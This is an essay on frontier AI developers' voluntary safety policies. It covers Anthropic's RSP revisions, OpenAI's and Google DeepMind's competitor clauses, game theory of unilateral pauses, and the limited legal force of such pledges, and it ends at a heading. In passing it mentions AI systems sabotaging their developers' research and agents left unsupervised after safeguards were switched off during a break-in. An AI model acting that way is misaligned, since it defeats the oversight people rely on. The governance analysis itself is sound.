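Version 3.0 removed one condition that was very close to taking effect, the lower research threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it was hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. The change probably made little practical difference to Anthropic, since it already had the required security and had just published its sabotage report on the model. The requirements that might have stopped the company applied at the higher thresholds, which its leaders thought it had a reasonable chance of reaching within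 two years.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic credited the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons misuse and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but that largely didn't happen. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

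Governments had also moved slowly, and the hardest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It also argued that pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

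Karnofsky goes further in his defence, because he thinks unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. The old policy required whatever would make the risk low, regardless of whether anyone could do it in time. In his experience, people work hard towards ambitious but achievable goals, while impossible ones distort their judgement. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would mean stopping for years, staff are under pressure to conclude that it hasn't. He expects assessments to be more honest under a policy that doesn't penalise the company for alarming conclusions.

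This argument is strong against a requirement that nobody can meet, but weaker against having any duty to stop, because a company could reduce the pressure on its staff by letting outsiders make the assessment. The new policy also leaves some of that pressure in place, since Anthropic still has commercial reasons to report that its models are safe.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they came to view the rewrite more favourably as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its commitment to pause and fall behind when it did, keep the commitment and use an exception to avoid pausing, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks,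 and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals.

Anthropic could also have added the Risk Reports and the Roadmap but kept its pause commitment until a model came near the higher thresholds. Karnofsky rejected this option because teams would have had to choose between working on achievable goals and preparing for impossible ones. The critic thezvi, who thinks Anthropic broke its promises, agrees that announcing the change early was better than waiting until the company wanted to break the old rule.

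### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, one of the angriest and most persistent critics, thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he called "obviously unworkable." He complains that Anthropic's staff had told people it was binding. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to back out, and that some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

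Those conversations were private, but one exchange from the policy's early days is public. When somebody complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. He also cited Anthropic's commitment that, by the time it reached the third safety level, it would develop conditions for halting beyond that level. This seems to be the promise about future tests that Anthropic dropped in March 2025, less than two months before it applied the third level to a model. Anthropic did name some higher thresholds in the same revision. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

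Another employee, Drake Thomas, thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, but that much of the first text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He counts himself among those who showed "pretty poor judgement". He accepts that the RSP helped recruit people who cared about safety, though he thinks talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI mattered more. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, denied that the company had made "any kind of U-turn". Karnofsky said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or of who had made important plans as a result.

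The earlier texts partly support each side. Anthropic can point to the opening paragraph of the first RSP, which describes a framework "that will evolve over time", and to the board's power to change the policy. The company had therefore reserved the right to amend it, so the rewrite did not breach the policy's own rules.

The critics have better evidence about what kind of change to expect. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that updates would define higher safety levels and make "course corrections" to existing ones, which hardly suggests removing the commitment to pause. It expected its main requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote, it ruled out measuring its models against those of other companies, writing that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours". As Williams and Freund recount, the first version of the policy envisaged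 loosening the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

In October 2024, Anthropic widened that exception so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anyone who read this should have known that the commitment to pause had limits, but the exception was in a footnote. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It therefore couldn't easily have used the exception, and changed the main rule instead.

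People who relied on the policy before October 2024 thus have the strongest complaint. On Scanlon's account of promising, their complaint rests on the assurance that Anthropic knowingly gave them, and it gave them a good deal through both the policy's text and its employees. Later readers have a different complaint. Thomas says that from January 2025 many staff could see discussion of something like version 3.0. Yet version 2.2, published that May, still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy. Anthropic had not yet decided to drop that commitment, but outsiders deciding whether to join or support the company would have wanted to know that it was considering it.

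### The insider footnote

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, awkwardly close to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards eight days later. It changed only a footnote about whom the company had to protect its model weights from. Previously, the security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

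Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained it in the changelog. It said the weapons threshold concerned many people getting access to an unguarded model, which a general way around the filters was more likely to cause than theft of the weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to the risk. The danger at the research threshold was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require theft.

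The argument about employees is plausible but incomplete, since a single insider who stole and published the weights could give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic had to judge that this was much less likely than a failure of the filters, and it published no estimate. It also knew by then which model was about to need the standard and roughly which security controls would be ready. Outsiders can't tell whether those controls would have met the old wording. If so, Anthropic could have avoided the suspicion by waiting a month to change the wording.

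### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI made larger changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It removed the Low and Medium grades, so a model no longer has to score Medium or below before release. OpenAI can now release a model graded High if it judges the safeguards sufficient, a test similar to the old one. It also added a competitor clause.

OpenAI loosened its framework more clearly when it removed persuasion from it. In 2024 it had rated its o1 model medium for persuasion, one grade below the level that would have barred the model's release. OpenAI said it would handle the risk by other means, including its usage policies. There was a reasonable case for the change, because political manipulation seldom fits a framework about harms on the scale of thousands of deaths. But those other means did not tie release to a persuasion threshold, so a much more persuasive later model would no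 longer have reached a limit that barred its release.

OpenAI announced a revision to its framework in August 2026, when one of the framework's conditions was already close to taking effect. The Hugging Face break-in and the doubts about Astra's cyber capability gave the company good reasons to tighten the framework. But the framework did not yet specify safeguards for Critical capability, and specifying them would replace an open-ended halt with a list of safeguards that OpenAI could complete. An amendment that adds safeguards can therefore also make it easier for a developer to proceed, and OpenAI had to write this one while a decision about a particular model was pending.

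### Making amendment costlier

The simplest protection is a delay between publishing a change and applying it. The delay works only if it is about as long as the halt the company might want to avoid. Suppose a model has reached a threshold and the safeguards will take four months to finish. If the company had to give only ten days' notice, it could amend the policy and avoid nearly all of the halt. Amending would gain it nothing if the required notice were six months, because the safeguards would be finished before the new text took effect.

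A six-month delay would have stopped Anthropic from using its insider footnote for the release of Opus 4. It would probably not have stopped version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted well before it expected to face the most expensive requirements. But critics, who first saw the official text when it was already in force, would have had time to argue before the decision was final.

A company could also promise that the policy in force when it starts training a model will govern that model until release. It could still relax the rules for the next model, but not for the one whose test results it had begun to see. But a mistaken rule would then last for another generation of models. The company could reduce this problem by immediately applying changes that tighten the policy.

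Requiring outside consent would be a stronger check than requiring a delay, because a patient company can wait out any delay. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is the obvious body to give consent, although thezvi doubts that its members and record justify much confidence. Only changes that loosen the policy should need consent, but somebody would have to decide which changes do that. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the commitment to pause and added the Risk Reports, and Williams and Freund needed some time to decide what they thought of the version as a whole. If the trust had been required to consent to each loosened clause separately, Anthropic could have introduced the reports immediately and argued for dropping the commitment on its own merits.

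Any of these rules would also have to apply to changes to the rule itself. If Anthropic adopted six months' notice under its present procedure, the board could repeal the notice period and amend the rest of the policy the same day. To prevent this, the company would need to give six months' notice of any change to the notice period. Similarly, if the trust had the power to refuse changes, the company would need the trust's consent to remove that power.

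## Conditions that depend on what competitors do

A developer can relax its safeguards without amending its policy if the policy already makes them depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written such clauses. The clauses differ most in what happens when a company can't tell what its rivals are doing.

### The clauses side by side

Anthropic sets out its clauses about competitors in Appendix A of its policy, which covers three scenarios. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The other applies when a rival adopts a better safeguard.

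The clause OpenAI added in April 2025 lets the company lower its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

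Google DeepMind's wording is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every developer of dangerous models adopts them. It called these safeguards recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It did not say what evidence would be enough to conclude that other developers had not done so.

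| Clause | Evidence needed | What the developer must or may do | If evidence about rivals is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Must have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead | No duty to delay |
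| Anthropic: competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Must match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it can | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic: a rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | No duty to match it |
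| OpenAI: a rival is careless | Rigorous confirmation | May lower its requirements, within the limits above | Requirements stay as they were |
| Google DeepMind: others don't adopt similar protocols | Not specified | May decline to adopt some protocols | Not specified |

If Anthropic and OpenAI both suspect but can't confirm that a rival's safeguards are poor, OpenAI has to keep its own requirements, while Anthropic has no duty to delay. Anthropic writes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

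Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to OpenAI's. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. If it did so, it would also have had to invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate the danger. It now starts from a lower level and promises more only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky correctly stresses that the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but the change in starting point still matters a great deal when evidence is scarce.

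Appendix A requires no delay in what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive. In such a race, Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are safe. It might be unable to show this even if the industry were generally careful. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to make a strong case for its safety, the chance that all five could do so would be 33 per cent.

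Anthropic's November ruling on automated research therefore didn't by itself oblige the company to delay. Anthropic would also have needed evidence about its competitors, and it can't observe them as closely as METR could observe Anthropic.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's absolute risk is the total danger it poses after its developer has applied safeguards. Its marginal risk is the danger it adds to that already posed by other available AI systems. If a free model already gives amateurs the same help with weapons, strict filters on another company's model inconvenience its customers and stop hardly anyone. This is the best argument for letting developers adjust their thresholds as the rest of the field changes.

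Every developer can claim low marginal risk at the same time. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models, which together create a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use one of the other four, so each company can truthfully report that its marginal risk is close to zero. None of these figures accounts for the 5 per cent chance that the models still create together.

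Marginal risk is also a poor guide to the danger that a model will cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals. Attackers can substitute one model for another, but a rival's badly behaved model doesn't make a company's own model any less likely to misbehave. If five models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe, the total chance is 4.9 per cent, and withdrawing any one of them would lower it by almost one percentage point. A company that wants to continue therefore has to argue that its presence makes the other developers safer, not just that the danger exists anyway.

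Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. If it justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors. These duties make its reasoning easier to criticise, but the comparison depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. Williams and Freund also warn that a company which can rely on a marginal-risk exception has an incentive to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot.

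### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's reason for making its promises depend on competitors is what economists call a collective-action problem, in which each party acting alone gets a worse result than all of them could get by acting together. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what all the developers do.
2. A developer that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful ones.
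3. A careful developer at the front lowers the total risk.
4. Therefore, a developer that pauses regardless of what its rivals do can raise the total risk.

The objection to conditions that depend on competitors is that a company is still responsible for the danger it creates, even though few people would deny that the total risk depends on all developers. Anthropic accepted this responsibility in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' risks did not make its own acceptable. It now replies that the combined risk is what matters to society. Williams and Freund argue that, if so, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation that would bind every developer, and that its efforts in early 2026 seemed to be less than its own argument requires. They acknowledge that the political environment was difficult. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments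 and audits, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and govern the pace of frontier development as a whole.

Whether a developer that pauses alone loses its lead depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind the other developers are. A pause might also influence those developers. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign that it took the risks seriously, and could have spurred action on the collective problem. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would not have the same effect.

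There are good reasons to doubt that rivals would follow. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that companies and policymakers fear losing the frontier to China. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's 2026 report on self-improving AI, as summarised by Fudan University, concluded that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. But the argument needs a stronger claim, that a pause by one laboratory would make the world more dangerous.

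Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat on its own. It is delaying its next model and pausing general releases, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may extend its own. He also says delaying the next model let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. So a developer can gain some safety from a short pause whatever its rivals do, although this is little evidence about a year-long pause.

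The phrase "less careful" also matters because if Anthropic paused and an equally careful company took the lead, total risk would not rise for that reason. Every leading developer could believe it is more careful than the others, but they can't all be right.

Amodei defends having a careful developer at the front by arguing that good practices spread. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in adopting it. Other developers can also copy published safety techniques. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it works best for a company in the lead, though he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

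thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and thinks even Anthropic's standard of safety is badly inadequate. He adds that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that the effect doesn't require a lead, but says it is weaker without one. The answer depends on whether the better practices reduce the danger by more than the faster race increases it, and neither writer has measured either effect. A company that spreads better weapons filters while shortening the time available to understand much more powerful models could easily do more harm than good.

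The argument shows that a lone pause could sometimes make things worse, but it doesn't justify continuing whenever evidence about rivals is missing. A company that accepted all three premises could still promise to pause unless it had strong evidence that a careless rival was about to take the lead.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally capable developers must each decide whether to pause. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice, counting its commercial interests and its concern for safety.

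| | The other developer pauses | The other developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 2 |

Each of the two developers does best, with a payoff of 4, if both pause, and worst, with a payoff of 0, if it pauses alone. It gets 3 if it continues while the other pauses, and 2 if both continue. Let *p* be the chance that the other developer pauses. Pausing is then worth 4*p* on average, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore at least as good when *p* is at least two thirds. If *p* is 50 per cent, a developer expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from continuing, so it continues even though it would prefer a joint pause. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will pause if it is sure enough that the other will too.

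Now suppose that a developer gets 5 instead of 3 if it continues while the other pauses, perhaps because it could capture the whole market. Continuing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every possible value of *p*, so the developer always does better by continuing. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls the companies' situation. Each developer still prefers both pausing to both continuing, but would rather continue while the other pauses.

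It is hard to tell which game the companies are playing. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's report on self-improving AI as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A developer in the assurance game would behave that way. But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he worries that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first and partly because he values AI's benefits. thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. If Amodei would still reject it, the scores above don't describe his view of a long pause, although he might favour a short one.

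### What pledges and verification can do

A developer's announcement alone is weak evidence that it will pause, even in the assurance game. A developer that secretly plans to continue gets 3 if the other pauses and 2 if the other continues, so it wants the other to believe its promise to pause. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about a similar game in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). Conditional pledges help the two developers recognise that a joint pause is possible, but each still needs a reason to believe the other.

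Verification can lead both developers to pause. If an inspector they both trust raises *p* from 50 to 90 per cent, pausing is worth 3.6 and continuing 2.9. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the other developer has paused is not enough, because continuing is then worth 5 and pausing only 4.

Verification can work in the prisoner's dilemma when each developer also promises to resume development if the other cheats. Suppose the scores build up evenly over a planned pause, and one developer cheats undetected for a fraction *d* of that time. It earns at a rate of 5 until its rival finds out, and at a rate of 2 once both are racing. Its total is 5*d* + 2(1 − *d*), or 2 + 3*d*, which is less than the 4 it would get from keeping the agreement if *d* is less than two thirds. In a twelve-month pause, inspections that were sure to catch cheating within eight months would remove the incentive to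 cheat. The deadline could be much shorter in practice, because a developer might use the first few months to build a lead that its rival could never close.

Inspecting AI companies is difficult partly because the evidence is valuable to their competitors, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Conclusions like these might be enough for a joint pause, since a rival that trusts the inspector needs to know only whether the other company has stopped. The inspector would also have to make sure that the company was not secretly training a model, including on computers it had not disclosed.

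Appendix A doesn't provide for an inspector, so Anthropic has to judge its competitors' safety from whatever it can find out, and its promise to match their safeguards applies only "as far as we can tell". Anthropic says that such commitments could help to avoid a race to the bottom if developers invest in showing clearly that they take safety seriously. By publishing a good Risk Report, a company can give its rivals some of the evidence they need. But the report doesn't oblige those rivals to do anything unless they have made similar promises.

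### How two policies can both permit less safety

Suppose developers A and B each promise to keep strict safeguards unless the other relaxes its own.

| A's safeguards | B's safeguards | Has A kept its promise? | Has B kept its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | Yes | Yes |
| Relaxed | Strict | No | Yes |
| Strict | Relaxed | Yes | No |
| Relaxed | Relaxed | Yes | Yes |

Neither developer may relax its safeguards first, but if both have relaxed them, neither is in breach. An honest mistake could lead to this outcome. If A wrongly concludes that B has relaxed its safeguards, A relaxes its own, and B then has sound evidence for doing the same. A may later discover its mistake, but by then B really has relaxed, so A has no duty to restore its safeguards.

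If both companies instead had clauses like Anthropic's, they could get stuck with the more modest safeguards even if neither made a mistake. Each would begin with those safeguards and have to adopt stronger ones only if it had a clear lead or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors were safe. Two closely matched companies could therefore wait for each other indefinitely without breaking a promise. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard works against this, and Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy it, but it applies only after a rival has adopted the better safeguard.

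If OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a careless rival, its policy requires it to remain more protective than that rival. Two companies with this rule, A and B, could not both use each other to justify weaker safeguards, because A cannot be stricter than B while B is stricter than A. But a third company could still give both a reason to lower theirs. Suppose A and B have safeguards that rate 10 on some scale, and company C releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 4. A and B could both drop to 5 and remain more protective than C. Each would also have to judge that its change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, but it could point out that C's model was already available.

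A fixed minimum would limit how far a careless company could lead others to weaken their protections. Anthropic set such a minimum when it promised to maintain its existing weapons protections, but it has set no comparable one for the stronger protections it recommends to the whole industry.

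## What legal force a voluntary policy has

Unless a statute such as California's SB 53 applies, American law does not generally require a company to follow its own policy. Anthropic, for example, has promised to maintain its existing protections against weapons misuse. If it quietly let them lapse to save computing power and no such statute applied, anyone seeking to hold it liable would have to show that the lapse also broke a contract, deceived consumers, misled investors or amounted to negligence.

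### Contract and reliance

A contract normally requires an offer, acceptance of that offer, and something given in return. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several airlines handed over passenger records for security research, and courts had to decide whether a policy on a company's website counts as an offer. Northwest Airlines had said on its website that it would share customers' information only to arrange their travel. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim in *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation* (2004) because the airline had made only a general statement of policy and the passengers didn't claim to have read it.

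A federal court in New York was more sympathetic in *In re JetBlue Airways Corp. Privacy Litigation* (2005). It didn't require passengers to show at the outset that they had each read JetBlue's privacy policy. But it dismissed their claim because they had lost no money.

A customer who sued Anthropic over the lapsed protections would face both obstacles, because Anthropic addresses its policy to the public, few customers read it, and a weaker weapons filter causes them no loss. The people whom an attacker might harm have no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic could also argue that any promise in the policy is illusory because the company can amend the text. A large customer could avoid most of these problems by writing the safeguards into its own contract with Anthropic, which would then owe them to that customer.

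Under promissory estoppel, a person who relied on a promise can sometimes enforce it without a contract. Whoever made the promise must have had reason to expect the reliance, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. In *Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Co.* (1959), a company promised a long-serving employee $200 a month for life whenever she chose to retire. She retired about eighteen months later. When new managers cut the payments, a Missouri court enforced the promise.

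The nearest equivalent would be a researcher who turned down another job because Anthropic had promised not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards. thezvi asks how far Anthropic benefited from people who acted on its promises, and some employees evidently told outsiders that the policy was binding. But in version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic followed its "public commitment not to train or deploy" with the view that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Its lawyers could argue that, by using the word "iterative", Anthropic warned readers to expect changes.

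The researcher would also have to show a loss, which would be difficult for an early recruit whose shares are now worth millions. Even if the researcher won, a court can limit the remedy to what justice requires, which would probably be money for the lost job rather than an order to stop training a model.

### Deceiving consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for a deceptive claim even without a contract or an injured customer. Federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and under its 1983 policy statement the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises.

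A 2004 FTC case bears directly on amendments. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent, then rented it out anyway. It later rewrote its privacy policy to allow the practice and applied the new text to information it had already collected. The FTC charged that the original promise was deceptive and the retroactive change unfair. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. By analogy, the FTC might object if Anthropic relaxed its policy and applied the change to a model that customers had already bought access to. The analogy is imperfect because Anthropic's customers could stop using the model, whereas Gateway's could not take their information back.

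Anthropic would be most exposed to legal challenge if it described the lapsed filters as still running. On its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, Anthropic tells the public how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. A false statement there about a current safeguard would be easier to challenge than a change of plan, because a company that later abandons a sincere promise did not necessarily deceive anyone when it made it.

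The legal position is less clear when a company discloses a change without drawing attention to it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's main version history did not explicitly mention dropping its promise about the fourth safety level. A marked-up comparison linked from the same page did discuss the change, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The FTC could argue that consumers shouldn't have to search a marked-up document for a broken promise, but it would have a stronger case if the company had disclosed nothing.

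The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Someone choosing a chatbot may care about who sees their conversations but hardly at all about whether it refuses to help strangers make weapons. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is helpful, although it concerned state law. Nike had defended the treatment of workers in its suppliers' factories, and an activist claimed that its statements were false. The court held that the statements were commercial speech, so Nike could be liable for misleading the public about how its shoes were made even if nothing was wrong with the shoes. AI developers likewise use safety to attract customers, including those who would never ask a chatbot about pathogens.

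Even if the FTC won, it generally couldn't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It could obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company broke it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order about its privacy practices. An order that required Anthropic to keep its weapons filters running would give that one promise much more force than it had in the policy. But only the FTC can bring a case under the federal ban, and it chooses which cases to pursue.

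### The lawsuits of 2026

No lawsuit or agency action reported in 2026 appears to be based on a developer's conditional safety policy, but several plaintiffs have used state law to challenge how developers manage dangerous models.

In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and want a court to bar further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. Their press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, says that executives' own warnings show the danger is imminent. The complaint alleges that the companies know there is "no reliable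 method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The nonprofits are using the companies' public statements to prove that the companies knew of the danger. A suit based on a safety policy would instead treat such statements as evidence of a promise.

LASST, a legal advocacy group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. A private plaintiff can sue under the unfair competition law only if it has lost money or property, and Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* says LASST counts the staff time and resources it spent dealing with the incident as its loss. LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off safeguards during testing and then failed to supervise its agents carefully. It could make the same case even if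 OpenAI had never published a Preparedness Framework.

Florida has come closer to a claim about broken assurances. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in June for allegedly misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT, but Hindustan Times describes the case as concerning harm to children and information given to school shooters. In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over similar harms to users. They also want to bar it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

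In *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an op-ed reposted by Today Headline, a Hawaii resident described his earlier federal lawsuit to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI demonstrated the safety measures it had called for. He complained that the company had abandoned safety promises, citing its pledge to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research and its April 2025 changes to the risks it would accept. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president. A developer might well make the same argument if a court were asked to enforce a pause clause, but the court could answer that holding a company to its own words is a much smaller task than regulating an industry.

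### What a company tells investors

Securities law forbids a company to mislead investors about facts that matter to them, but courts give companies a lot of room in describing their values. The leading case on corporate codes is *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). HP's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an investigation found that he had violated the ethics code the company had promoted. Investors claimed that HP had misled them. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states disagreed, calling such a code "inherently aspirational". HP had described how its employees should behave, but had not promised that they always would.

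Safety claims can be more definite than HP's code. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, investors alleged that the company had given them a falsely low injury rate and exaggerated its commitment to safety. A federal court let the case go ahead in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2012), and the case later settled for $265 million. Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider" a pause resembles HP's code, but its promise to publish Risk Reports every three to six months is more like Massey's injury rate, because anyone can check whether Anthropic has kept it.

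The law is stricter about a company's initial public offering. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, was materially false or misleading when it took effect, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Congress has given companies some protection for forecasts that carry suitable warnings, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

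Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October 2026, with more than 90 pages of risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) had predicted that talking frankly about the dangers, which had done the company little harm, would now begin to hurt it. A blunt warning would give plaintiffs an admission to quote. If Anthropic was too reassuring, its own staff could contradict it. Evan Hubinger, one of its senior researchers, had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the company played down the danger and tried to sound as ordinary as possible.

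Some of Anthropic's statements to investors would be much easier to challenge than others. Wang and Soni (2026), who saw a draft in September, report the first statement below in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The others come from the versions that Zinner compared.

| What Anthropic told investors | Kind of statement | What would make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
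| "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI | Opinion | Anthropic doesn't believe it |
| It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards | Warning | This has already happened |
| It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold | Fact | It had privately designated one |
| It has met the threshold, judging by expected models and overall progress | Judgement | It doesn't believe this, or leaves out facts that undermine its basis |

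Within a week, Anthropic revised the warning to admit that this had already happened. If it had kept its October wording until the registration statement took effect, investors could have argued that the warning misled them. In *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), the appeals court that had decided the HP case held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred. Alphabet had referred investors to its existing warnings about security problems without mentioning a flaw it had found in Google+, its social network.

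Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to keep the paragraph about the threshold up to date, which may be why the determination of 10 November appeared in the prospectus before Anthropic announced it anywhere else. Under the RSP, the company could have waited until its next Risk Report to disclose it. But securities law didn't require Anthropic to explain the determination fully, and the company told investors only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

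Investor lawsuits protect investors' money, which may have little to do with public safety. Suppose Anthropic secretly dropped a safeguard, released a model early and made an extra $2 billion. If nothing went wrong and the share price rose, investors would have no loss to recover, even though the company had exposed everyone else to more danger. They could sue after a catastrophe or scandal, but by then the model would have been in use for months.

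### Negligence

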